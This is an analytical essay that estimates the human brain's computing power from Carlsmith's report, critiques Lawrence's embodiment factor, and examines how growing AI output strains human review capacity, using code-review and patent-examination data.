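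These figures are very uncertain. One of the networks takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to simulate one second of activity, and simulating more cells adds little computation, because the cells share every layer except the last. Dividing this by the ten or so cells in a typical experiment gives 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith divides by 2,500 cells instead, which makes his estimate from this network about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, 200 times lower.

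Carlsmith's summary of the report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also works through an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into categories, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In the middle case, the network would need 100 times more computation to match human accuracy, and the brain would use 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of its capacity for the task:

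10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other choices for the two assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls his own values for them "very made-up", so the overlap with the first method's range only weakly supports that range.

### Energy limits and traversed edges per second

The third method looks for an upper limit in physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

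20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erased bits per second

If every FLOP erased eight bits, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. With the multiplying circuits in today's chips, which erase many more bits per FLOP, the limit would be about 10^19 FLOP/s. Matching the brain could require more than either figure, since a computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several physicists and neuroscientists he consulted were confident that the brain falls far short of these limits.

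The fourth method estimates computation from communication, on the grounds that a system gains little from arithmetic units that sit idle waiting for data. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is a measure of how well a supercomputer moves data. It is the number of connections (edges) the computer follows each second while searching a huge random network. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge and estimated the brain at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. A brain with the same ratio would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

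AI Impacts' range for TEPS is almost exactly the product of its estimates of the number of synapses (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) and the firing rate (0.1 to 2 per second). The method therefore counts the same signals as the first one and isn't independent evidence, but it assumes about 550 FLOP for each signal instead of 1 to 100. The 550 comes from how engineers built eight supercomputers, and there is no particular reason for a brain to have the same ratio of FLOP to TEPS. The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion to FLOP, as a direct comparison of how brains and computers move signals, though this assumes that a spike is comparable to a step in a graph search.

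The computer scientist Paul Christiano instead compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a chip that does up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and judged the brain's communication capacity to be similar or lower. If the brain's computing capacity is also comparable, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough, which is at most a hundredth of what AI Impacts' method gives. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and gave this method little weight.

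### The conclusion and its uncertainty

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed at less than 10 per cent. Both figures reflect his own judgment, and they differ by a factor of a million, so papers that quote only the first make his estimate look far more precise than it is.

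Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but did not choose them to represent the field, and he suspects that the selection favored people sympathetic to low estimates. He also finds the arguments for lower estimates more convincing than those for higher ones. One such argument is that neurons are noisy and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. In one study of local networks with thousands of neurons, about ten variables captured the activity. A computer with reliable parts might need to model only those ten variables.

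Hardware this fast already existed in 2020. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and ten V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, could together reach 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith warns against concluding from his estimate that human-level AI is near, because developers would still have to create the software, and training a system takes far more computation than running it.

### Can one neuron be a deep network?

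The bottom row of the table of neuron models is the strongest evidence for a much higher figure. It comes from a study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, which Neuron published in 2021. Carlsmith discusses the 2020 preprint. The researchers fed random input to a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. This network does about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the figure of 10^15.

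Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to incoming signals in a complicated way. When the team removed their effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain needs this much. Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network could probably do the job, and their network predicted every spike and the exact voltage, which may be more detail than any task requires. The team also tested the network against a simulation, which may itself be wrong about living neurons. Moreover, the computation needed to predict something doesn't show what that thing can compute. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. As a direct test, the team proposed trying to teach a real neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If the neuron learned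 it, that would be strong evidence for the higher figure.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect less. Much of a neuron's extra computation takes place in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. These form a tree, so each branch combines only its own share of the inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each step that transforms a sum takes ten. A neuron without branches needs 1,010 FLOP per update. With ten branches that each transform their sum, it needs 1,120, or 11 per cent more.

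But this argument works only if the model processes all the inputs at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation for inputs only when spikes arrive. With 1,000 inputs, that may be about one spike per millisecond. If the model had to recalculate 100 dendritic branches every millisecond whether or not spikes arrived, the branches would take hundreds of times more computation than the inputs. Carlsmith says dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire.

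### Learning, chemical signals and other cells

The brain can learn new skills, so the estimate has to include the computation this takes. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal for learning, which keeps the total within his original range. His main evidence is that known learning methods take only a few times more computation than running a network without learning. Several experts estimate that the usual method for training artificial networks takes about twice as much computation as running them. The rule of six FLOP per parameter for training and two for a forward pass makes it three times, but the difference hardly matters in a range that spans a factor of 10,000. The brain's energy use also supports his estimate, since more than half of the cortex's energy goes into ordinary signaling between neurons, which leaves less than half for learning.

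This evidence depends on learning happening mainly at synapses, but nobody knows how the brain learns. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so modeling them could require much more computing power.

Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how groups of cells behave. Carlsmith expects these chemicals to add little to the brain's computing power, because they travel slowly and carry the same signal to many cells. Some, such as neuropeptides, are also released rarely. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times before one of its terminals releases a single packet of them.

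Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, help to control synapses and may process information too. There are about as many glia as neurons, so if each took as much computation as a neuron, they would at most double the total. They probably take less, since a glial cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

The argument is weaker for electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells. They are less common than chemical synapses, but a model may have to update them every millisecond, compared with about once a second for chemical synapses. They would then account for most of the estimated computation unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as a minor part of information processing.

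### Does a brain have a unique operation count?

Counting a system's parts can lead to a large overestimate of its computing power. The V100, a computer chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This is 200,000 times what the chip can do, because each FLOP takes many transistors.

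By the same logic, spikes and synapses could be the wrong level to count at, and nobody knows the right one. Even complete data might not settle the question. In 2017 Kording and the neuroscientist Eric Jonas applied standard methods from brain research to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate every part of it, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip processed information.

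A chip at least has a definite answer, because its designers built it to do FLOP and can say how many. Carlsmith finds no such answer for the brain and distinguishes four things that its "equivalent" in FLOP/s could mean:

- the computation needed to do the same tasks in any way at all
- the computation needed to do them in a brain-like way
- the computation needed by a system that developers could realistically find or train
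- some other analogy with a computer's speed

The first has a definite minimum, but studying one brain can't reveal it, just as studying one bridge can't reveal the fewest bricks that could span a river. The second depends on how brain-like the system has to be, and any choice of that is somewhat arbitrary. So a certain number of FLOP/s may be enough for a given task, but the brain doesn't "perform" any single number of FLOP/s.

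Some experts told Carlsmith that a neuron's limited input and output suggest that it does simple calculations. He replies that a problem with a small input and output can still require a lot of computation. For example, factoring RSA-240, a number of only about 800 bits, took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. He thinks the experts may still be right, since neurons don't seem to be doing anything like that.

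### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, used his analysis to forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a 2020 draft report, Cotra compared the training compute such a system might need with several quantities from biology, called biological anchors. The lowest is the computation in a human brain from birth to about age 32, or a billion seconds:

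10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is an estimate of the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The anchors between the lowest and the highest assume an AI about as large as a brain and estimate how much training it would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined the result with trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. In the draft, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by about 2050 at roughly 50 per cent, and in 2022 moved that date to about 2040.

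The largest training runs have passed the lowest anchor. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which equals 500 brain lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s. Even if the brain needed 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime would come to 10^26 FLOP, still less than Grok 4's training. But models trained with far more than one lifetime of computation have lacked abilities that people acquire in one. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 38 lifetimes of computation at 10^15 FLOP/s, reads and writes only text and can't learn to drive a car.

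On some tasks, a lifetime's worth of computation does seem about right. DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 3.4 lifetimes. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2, a later model built on the same series, had scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the 2024 Putnam competition, close to the perfect score in Carlsmith's example. But it is unclear whether the model learned more or less efficiently than a person, because V3's training amounts to 340 lifetimes if the brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s, and only 3 per cent of one lifetime if it needs 10^17.

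The computing power needed to run these models casts more doubt on anchors that assume AI needs as much as the brain. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 98 billion FLOP per token and writes about 167 tokens per second, so it uses about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is about a sixtieth of the 10^15 FLOP/s estimated for the brain, yet the model writes almost 60 times as fast as a lecturer speaks. For a good deal of work with text, the brain estimate now looks too high, though a system that could do every human task might still need more computing power than DeepSeek V4 Pro uses.

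Errors in the brain estimate affect such a forecast relatively little. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. At this rate, a hundredfold error in the brain's FLOP/s would shift the date at which a training run reaches a given anchor by less than three years. The choice among anchors matters much more, because the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10^17. The brain's FLOP/s can't determine that choice, which depends on what kind of training produces which abilities.

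### Counting data centers in brains

Two papers from 2026 divide the world's AI computing capacity by an estimate for one brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems with stable goals, personalities and similar traits might exist by 2050. In one of his two approaches, Shiller put the capacity of AI chips in 2025 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, based mainly on Nvidia's sales, and used Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s as the human benchmark. The table repeats the division for both ends of Carlsmith's main range. The last column assumes that 0.1 per cent of the capacity goes to systems with these traits, which is within the range Shiller considers plausible.

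| FLOP/s for one brain | Brain-equivalents in 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s | With 0.1 per cent of the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.3 billion | 1.3 million |
| 10^15 | 13 million | 13,000 |
| 10^17 | 130,000 | 130 |

The same chips have the computing power of as many brains as there are people in India or in a small city, depending on which figure one picks from the range Carlsmith considers plausible. At the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s per brain implied by Beniaguev's network, they would match six or seven brains.

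The capacity figure is also uncertain. It assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed, but real jobs often achieve less than half of that. It also depends on the number format. Nvidia's B200 is about eight times faster with 4-bit numbers than with the more precise TF32 format, so choosing a different format could change the count of brains severalfold.

Shiller also uses a language model as the benchmark for a mind. By his rule of two FLOP per parameter for each token, Llama 3.1 405B needs 8.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s to process 100 tokens per second. He mistakenly gives a figure about ten times higher, 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which would be almost as much computing power as a human brain has. He treats all these results as tentative and mainly concludes that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds.

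In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates AI computing power from electricity use instead of chip sales. Data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts. Sharma divides by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overheads, then assumes that 5 to 30 per cent of the rest powers AI, at 10^12 FLOP per joule. The result is 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which Sharma converts to between 10^5 and 10^7 brain-equivalents. Dividing by the paper's own range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain gives a low end of about 20,000, a fifth of the paper's figure.

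Sharma describes the brain-equivalent, set at 10^16 FLOP/s, as a rough yardstick and not a claim about minds, but doesn't always use it that way. Sharma treats one brain-equivalent per person as enough for everyone to have an AI assistant that works continuously at the pace of their own cortex. An assistant like DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about a six-hundredth of that capacity to write an answer. Computing capacity also can't produce a working mind without the software to run one, so 13 million brain-equivalents could support 13 million human-level systems, many more, or none.

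Using a different estimate of the brain's computing power can reverse a conclusion. Sharma finds that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than current AI hardware. If the brain runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it would do 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, or 50 times the paper's figure for chips. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it would do 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, and the chips would be twice as efficient.

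## Lawrence's embodiment factor: dividing operations by bits

An estimate of the brain's computing power is also one half of a ratio that joins operations to bits. Neil Lawrence, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, proposed it as a basic property of any intelligence, human or machine. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, calls it the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = compute power ÷ communication bandwidth

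A system with a high factor computes far more than it can express. At one extreme is a mind that can't communicate at all, which Lawrence calls totally locked in. At the other is a system that shares everything it computes, which he thinks is little more than a sensor for the systems it is connected to. (The paper's abstract has the fraction upside down, but the paper itself and his later talks divide computation by communication.)

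| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Compute power | About 10^10 FLOP/s | About 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Communication | About 10^9 bits per second | About 100 bits per second |
| Embodiment factor | About 10 | About 10^16 |

The machine in the table is an ordinary computer of the time with a gigabit network port. For human communication, Lawrence rounds up a 1998 estimate that talking and reading reach at most 60 bits per second. For human computation, he uses a 2009 estimate of the computing power needed to fully simulate the brain, and puts a question mark after it.

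The two factors differ by fifteen orders of magnitude, eight from the brain's supposed lead in computation and seven from the computer's lead in communication. Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, and a computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine and tires that suit it.

### Trust and System Zero

Lawrence uses the factor to explain how people understand each other. Because they can put only a tiny part of their thinking into words, they have to keep mental models of one another and correct those models with the few bits that get through. His example is a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A woman who has just lost her mother sits silently on the sofa. Her partner comes home and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favorite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she now knows that her partner knows.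 Lawrence likens the drink to a parity check, a single bit that computers use to confirm that a message arrived intact.

The scene illustrates how much a few bits can convey when the receiver already knows the context. Lawrence also speculates that the sense of self, and perhaps consciousness, developed because people had to model themselves and others through such a narrow channel. The ratio alone is not evidence for this, since unplugging a computer's network cable makes its embodiment factor infinite without giving it a sense of self.

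Limited bandwidth also matters for trust. People choose what to reveal, and they reveal more to those they trust. Lawrence argues that they preserve their freedom of action by keeping some motives private. *The Atomic Human* (Lawrence, 2026), a lecture on AI and institutions, extends the point to organizations, where autonomy depends on trust and trust on a shared culture.

Algorithms that record what people read, click and buy get around this protection. With enough data, they can predict and influence behavior without deeply understanding anyone's motives. Lawrence calls them System Zero because they act on people beneath System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking), terms popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System Zero can do harm without being sentient, by giving people what they want in the moment, such as news that confirms their prejudices,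 rather than what they aspire to. Lawrence's remedies include machines that can justify their decisions in terms people understand.

The argument about influence is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the size of the embodiment factor. System Zero's fast connection is between the algorithm and the data on millions of people. The algorithm's output still reaches each reader at reading speed, about 20 bits per second, so its influence comes from selecting which bits to send.

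Lawrence's view of what machines can understand has become harder to defend. In *AI and Security* (Lawrence, 2025), the notes for a talk, he still writes that computers have no complex internal model of who people are. But in the same notes he calls language models "human-analogue machines", which reconstruct human decisions from data, and credits them with an understanding of human culture. Modelling the writers can help a language model predict what people write, regardless of how fast it can send and receive data.

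### Five billion years to communicate one second

Lawrence returned to the idea in his book *The Atomic Human* (2024). A University of Cambridge announcement of a talk on the book describes human intelligence as "evolved, locked-in, embodied". One of the book's examples is Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine Elle, who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke in 1995. He wrote a memoir by blinking to select letters, which took two minutes per word.

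Lawrence assigns 12 bits to each word, a figure from Shannon, so Bauby communicated 6 bits per minute. A person speaking 160 words per minute communicates about 2,000 bits per minute, or 33 bits per second. This is a third of the rate in the 2017 table. It is higher than the 13 bits per second estimated for conversation because Lawrence's 12 bits per word don't account for context.

The talks express the embodiment factor as the time a system would need to communicate one second's worth of its computation. Lawrence (2026) was still using this table in July 2026:

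| | Computer | Speaker | Bauby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per minute | Billions | 2,000 | 6 |
| Calculations per second | About 10^11 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Time to communicate one second's computation | 20 minutes | 5 billion years | 15 trillion years |

The times in the last row don't follow from the rows above. If each calculation yields one bit, the speaker needs about 950 million years and Bauby about 320 billion. The text of *AI and Security* gives the speaker 15 billion years, which matches a brain that does 16 billion billion calculations per second. Lawrence takes that speed from a weather computer at the UK's Met Office, but the computer ran at 16 million billion, which gives the speaker 15 million years.

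A more basic problem is that an operation is not a bit that has to be sent. A receiver who can repeat a calculation gains no information from a list of its intermediate results. Llama 3.1 405B does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer, but a second copy of the model could reproduce nearly all of that arithmetic from the prompt and the finished answer, which takes up only about 8,500 bits. A brain, unlike a machine, can't send its program to another brain. That is a real difference in what people and machines can share, but the billions of years don't measure it.

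Lawrence also compares communication rates alone. In his recent talks, two machines exchange 600 billion bits per minute, 300 million times the 2,000 bits per minute of a human speaker. That is about the ratio of the speed of light to walking pace. *Business and the Atomic Human* (Lawrence, 2025) describes generative AI as an information amplifier "with a multiplier of 300,000,000", but this figure compares a network connection between machines with human speech. DeepSeek V4 Pro writes almost 60 times as fast as a lecturer speaks, so the multiplier is about five million times too high for a model's written output.

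### Counting both sides the same way

Kamble compared a machine's operations with a person's bits. Lawrence avoids this mismatch by giving both an internal rate and an external rate for the machine and for the person, so their embodiment factors have the same unit, FLOP per bit. The factor still can't show which is faster, because a person who thought and spoke twice as fast would have the same factor.

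Lawrence's numbers for people and machines are not directly comparable, even in the same units, because he obtained them in different ways. The brain's 10^18 FLOP/s is the computation needed to simulate its mechanisms, while the computer's 10^10 FLOP/s is the arithmetic it performs. Simulating a chip's transistors would take far more operations than the chip itself performs.

The figures for communication differ even more. The 100 bits per second for a person is an estimate of the information speech conveys, whereas the gigabit per second is the capacity of a cable. If we count all the bits sent, regardless of what they convey, a person on a high-definition video call sends about 8 million bits per second. Dividing 10^18 by that rate gives a human factor of about 10^11 instead of 10^16, even though the person's speech is the same.

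A fairer comparison uses the same task and the same kind of receiver. When Llama 3.1 405B writes ordinary English for a fluent reader, it does about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per delivered bit. For a person, Carlsmith's central estimate and the usual rate of behavior give

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 10 bits per second = 10^14 FLOP per bit

The human factor is then about 560 times the machine's, so the gap has shrunk from fifteen orders of magnitude to a little under three. The machine's factor rose by ten orders of magnitude because its operations are now divided by the bits in a model's text instead of the capacity of a port, and the human factor fell by two.

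Even this smaller gap is uncertain. The table shows how many times higher the human embodiment factor is, assuming 10 bits per second, for three estimates of the brain's computing power and three ways of writing the same text.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | 405B with ten hidden tokens per visible token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 280 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 10^15 | 28,000 | 560 | 50 |
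| 10^17 | 2.8 million | 56,000 | 5,000 |

In the top right cell the machine has the higher factor, so in Lawrence's terms it is more locked in than the person.

The embodiment factor depends on the task as much as on the estimates used. The 405B model's yes-or-no answer after 10,000 hidden tokens took about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per bit, close to the 10^16 that Lawrence gave for humans. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a person who thinks for a minute before answering such a question uses 6 × 10^16 FLOP per bit. The factor therefore describes a system doing a particular task, rather than the fixed property of an intelligence that Lawrence was looking for.

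The embodiment factor may be useful as a rough measure of how much computation goes into each bit of an answer. Lawrence remarks that Bauby, who could say very little, could put more thought into each word. A reasoning model's hidden tokens similarly let it do more computation for each word of its answer. But the ratio counts wasted computation as well as useful computation, so a high value doesn't show that an answer is good.

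### Copying a model and sending a file

Lawrence's contrast does hold for information that machines have already stored. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B is a file of about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. A connection carrying 600 billion bits per minute transfers it in 11 minutes, and the receiving computer then has everything the model learned in 31 million chip-hours of training. At 10 bits per second, the transfer would take more than 20,000 years.

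People have no such file to send. A surgeon can describe and demonstrate an operation, but the student still has to practice. A faster connection to the brain might not change this much. Jiang lists instant skill acquisition among the hopes for high-capacity implants, but counts learning itself among the constraints on what they can achieve. Lawrence wrote in 2017 that the hot-drink scene would make no sense between two computers, because one could download itself onto the other and have a permanent companion.

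Machines can also pool what they learn as they learn it. During Llama's training, thousands of chips worked on different text and combined their corrections at every step, so each update to the model drew on the text from every chip. A thousand people who read different books can share what they learned only by telling each other about it.

A machine can also send stored text at the full speed of its connection. An hour's lecture at 160 words per minute takes up about 384,000 bits as a plain text file, and Lawrence's connection would send it in about 40 microseconds. The lecturer needs an hour to deliver the same words, so the machine is about 90 million times faster. Lawrence's ratio of 300 million is about three times larger, but this time the lecturer and the machine are sending the same text.

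But DeepSeek V4 Pro would need more than a minute to write the lecture, however fast the port, and a model that received the text would need time to process it. Two AI agents working on a new problem in text are therefore limited mainly by how fast they read, reason and write. They approach port speed only when they exchange existing files, records or parameters. Parameters are useful only to a machine that can run the same model, so Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose parameters are incompatible, would have to exchange text or other data.

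Copying a model copies its faults as well as its skills. In *AI and Security*, Lawrence warns that AI can amplify a mistake across many systems. Ten thousand copies of a model can do the work of a large staff, but if they all misjudge the same kind of case, they are much less able to catch each other's mistakes than ten thousand people with different training would be.

### Storage, channel and coupling

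Lawrence would probably accept new numbers without giving up the idea. He called the entries in his 2017 table rough approximations, and his conclusions about trust and mutual understanding require only that people think much more than they can say. Even at the low end of Carlsmith's main range, a person would do 10^12 operations for each bit of behavior.

In *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, the notes for an earlier talk, Lawrence explains that his large figure for the brain covers all the neuron firings behind conscious thought, unconscious thought and movement. That is a reasonable definition of the brain's computation, but it makes speech too narrow a measure of the brain's output. Since the numerator includes the computation behind movement, the denominator should also include the signals that control movement.

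Lawrence's best reply is a distinction he now draws himself in *The Atomic Human* (2026), a talk on organizations in the age of AI. He separates storage, channels and couplings, which are the interfaces between systems. A model's parameters are then storage, the network cable is a channel, and a chat window is a coupling between a person and a machine. On this reading, both figures can be right, because the 300 million describes the channel between machines and the much slower rate of writing text describes the coupling to people.

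This reply justifies comparing communication rates but undermines the use of a single ratio. Meta connected its H100 chips with links of 400 gigabits per second, so at full speed a chip does about 2,500 FLOP for each bit its link can carry. A person reading Llama's answer receives one bit for every 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP. The same kind of chip therefore has an embodiment factor about 70 million times higher when it communicates with a person than when it communicates with another chip.

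In the same talk, Lawrence says the old bottleneck was between people and information, and that generative AI has eased it by giving people a new way to work with computers. He says the new bottleneck is accountability, which lies between people and society. He warns of "agentic debt", which builds up when organizations delegate work to AI agents without clear limits or authority. An organization can copy an agent in minutes, but this doesn't add people who can answer for what the copies do.

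## Human oversight when machines produce more than people can check

Kamble's 2026 paper, deposited in the open repository Zenodo, is an attempt to derive design rules from the difference in speed between machines and the people who supervise them. It contrasts a "120-bit human" with a "Teraflop machine" and proposes a layer between them that would work like an electrical transformer stepping down a high voltage for a household device.

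This proposal comes from one author, Kamble, and is the second volume of a series on assistants that take part in people's thinking. Its main component would translate a system's conclusions into plain-language disclosures short enough for a person who takes in 120 bits per second. A running score would show users what the system had processed and concluded, and how much agency, authorship and autonomy they still had. Kamble adds a "Cognitive Governance Law" with four conditions: human intent stays sovereign, some domains can't be delegated, people can contest results, and the governance rules stay with a task when it moves between systems. The law prescribes what systems must do, so no observation could refute it, although Kamble calls it falsifiable. Designers could still use the conditions as requirements.

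### Three errors and a sound premise

The comparison behind the proposal has three errors. Kamble's figure of 560 trillion operations for one GPT-4 forward pass is a thousand times too high. The paper also compares operations with bits, and it compares the total for one pass with a human rate per second.

A designer who relied on the figure of 120 bits per second, which comes from an old calculation about immediate memory, would make the disclosures far too long. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that rate equals 24 words per second, or 1,440 words per minute, which is about six times the normal reading speed of 238 words per minute.

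Even with the corrected figure of 560 billion operations per token, people can't follow everything a system does. A person doing one operation per second would need almost 18,000 years to retrace the computation for a single token. But reviewers supervise a language model by checking its output, such as a change to a program, a report or a decision on a loan, not by redoing its arithmetic. Their workload depends on how many of these outputs arrive and how long each takes to check.

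In *Leverage Laws*, Loosmore (2026) tries to measure the exchange between a person and an agent in useful bits per hour, but leaves open how to tell which bits are useful. The paper's central ratio, which doesn't depend on bits, divides the hours of human work that an agent replaces by the hours a person spends specifying the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result.

### Outputs, review time and reviewers' hours

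Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit on oversight as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the number of hours a reviewer needs to check one properly, and C is the number of reviewer hours available in that period. If V × L is larger than C, reviewers can properly check only a share C/(V × L) of the outputs, so they have to skip some or rush them all. Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hardly in doubt, but L is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as a proper check.

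Software development gives a realistic example of how much machine-assisted work people have to check. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

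The table shows the review load if every developer reviews as much code as they submit. The figures are based on two assumptions that don't come from the study: a line of code takes as long to read as ten words of prose (about 24 lines per minute), and a careful review covers 200 lines per hour. The last column shows a hypothetical case with ten times the output of April 2026.

| Per developer and month | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Ten times April 2026 |
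|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 21.2 | 44.3 | 443 |
| Lines in each (median) | 35 | 61 | 61 |
| Hours to read every line once | 0.5 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Hours for careful review | 3.7 | 13.5 | 135 |

Multiplying by the median probably understates the load, since a few pull requests tend to be very long. Even by this estimate, carefully reviewing every pull request takes 3.6 times as long in April 2026 as in early 2025, although the number of pull requests only doubled.

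Suppose each developer can set aside 20 hours a month for review. That is enough to review April 2026's output carefully. At ten times that output, 20 hours is still enough to read every line once, but covers only 15 per cent of the careful review. Judging oversight capacity by reading speed would miss this shortfall, because most of a reviewer's time goes into working out what a change does and whether it should do that. Behavioral throughput is also a poor guide, because a decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit but takes about 18 minutes of careful work.

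A tenfold increase in output is plausible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a stage of adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once while a person monitors them "by exception".

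The review time L can also change. In posts collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), programmers complain that AI-written code comes without a rationale, so the reviewer has to work out its purpose. These complaints are opinions rather than measurements of review time. Naito expects better models to shorten only part of the work. A reviewer has to decide what kind of statement an output contains, judge it, and respond, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. More accurate models make judging easier, but they don't reduce the time needed to respond, and if they lead to more accepted outputs, people have more to act on.

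### What happens when time per item shrinks

The best evidence on hurried review comes from the US patent office and predates language models. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used data on more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, but the time allowed falls by 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion to a higher pay grade, so the same person has less time to review similar applications after each promotion.

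From the lowest grade in the comparison to the highest, the allowance fell by about half, and the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, the kind that takes the most work. The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Inventors who received an American patent from an examiner after such a promotion were less likely to get one for the same invention in Europe or Japan, where the offices spend more on each application.

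Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which could have made them more lenient. But Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of experience from that of the time allowance, because promotions don't come at fixed years of service and some don't change the allowance. Supervisors also assign applications within a technical field roughly at random, so senior examiners weren't just getting better inventions.

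By law, a patent examiner who can't state a reason for rejection has to grant the patent, so examiners who lack time err toward approval rather than at random. The same should happen wherever a reviewer can approve an AI's work with one click but must explain a refusal. Requiring reasons for approval would remove that bias, but it would also lengthen L.

Recent measurements of code review show that people are not keeping up with the growth in AI output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Under the table's assumptions, developers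 would have needed only 13.5 hours a month to review everything carefully. Either careful review takes longer than that, developers had less time for it, or they no longer thought it worth doing.

The code did not get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

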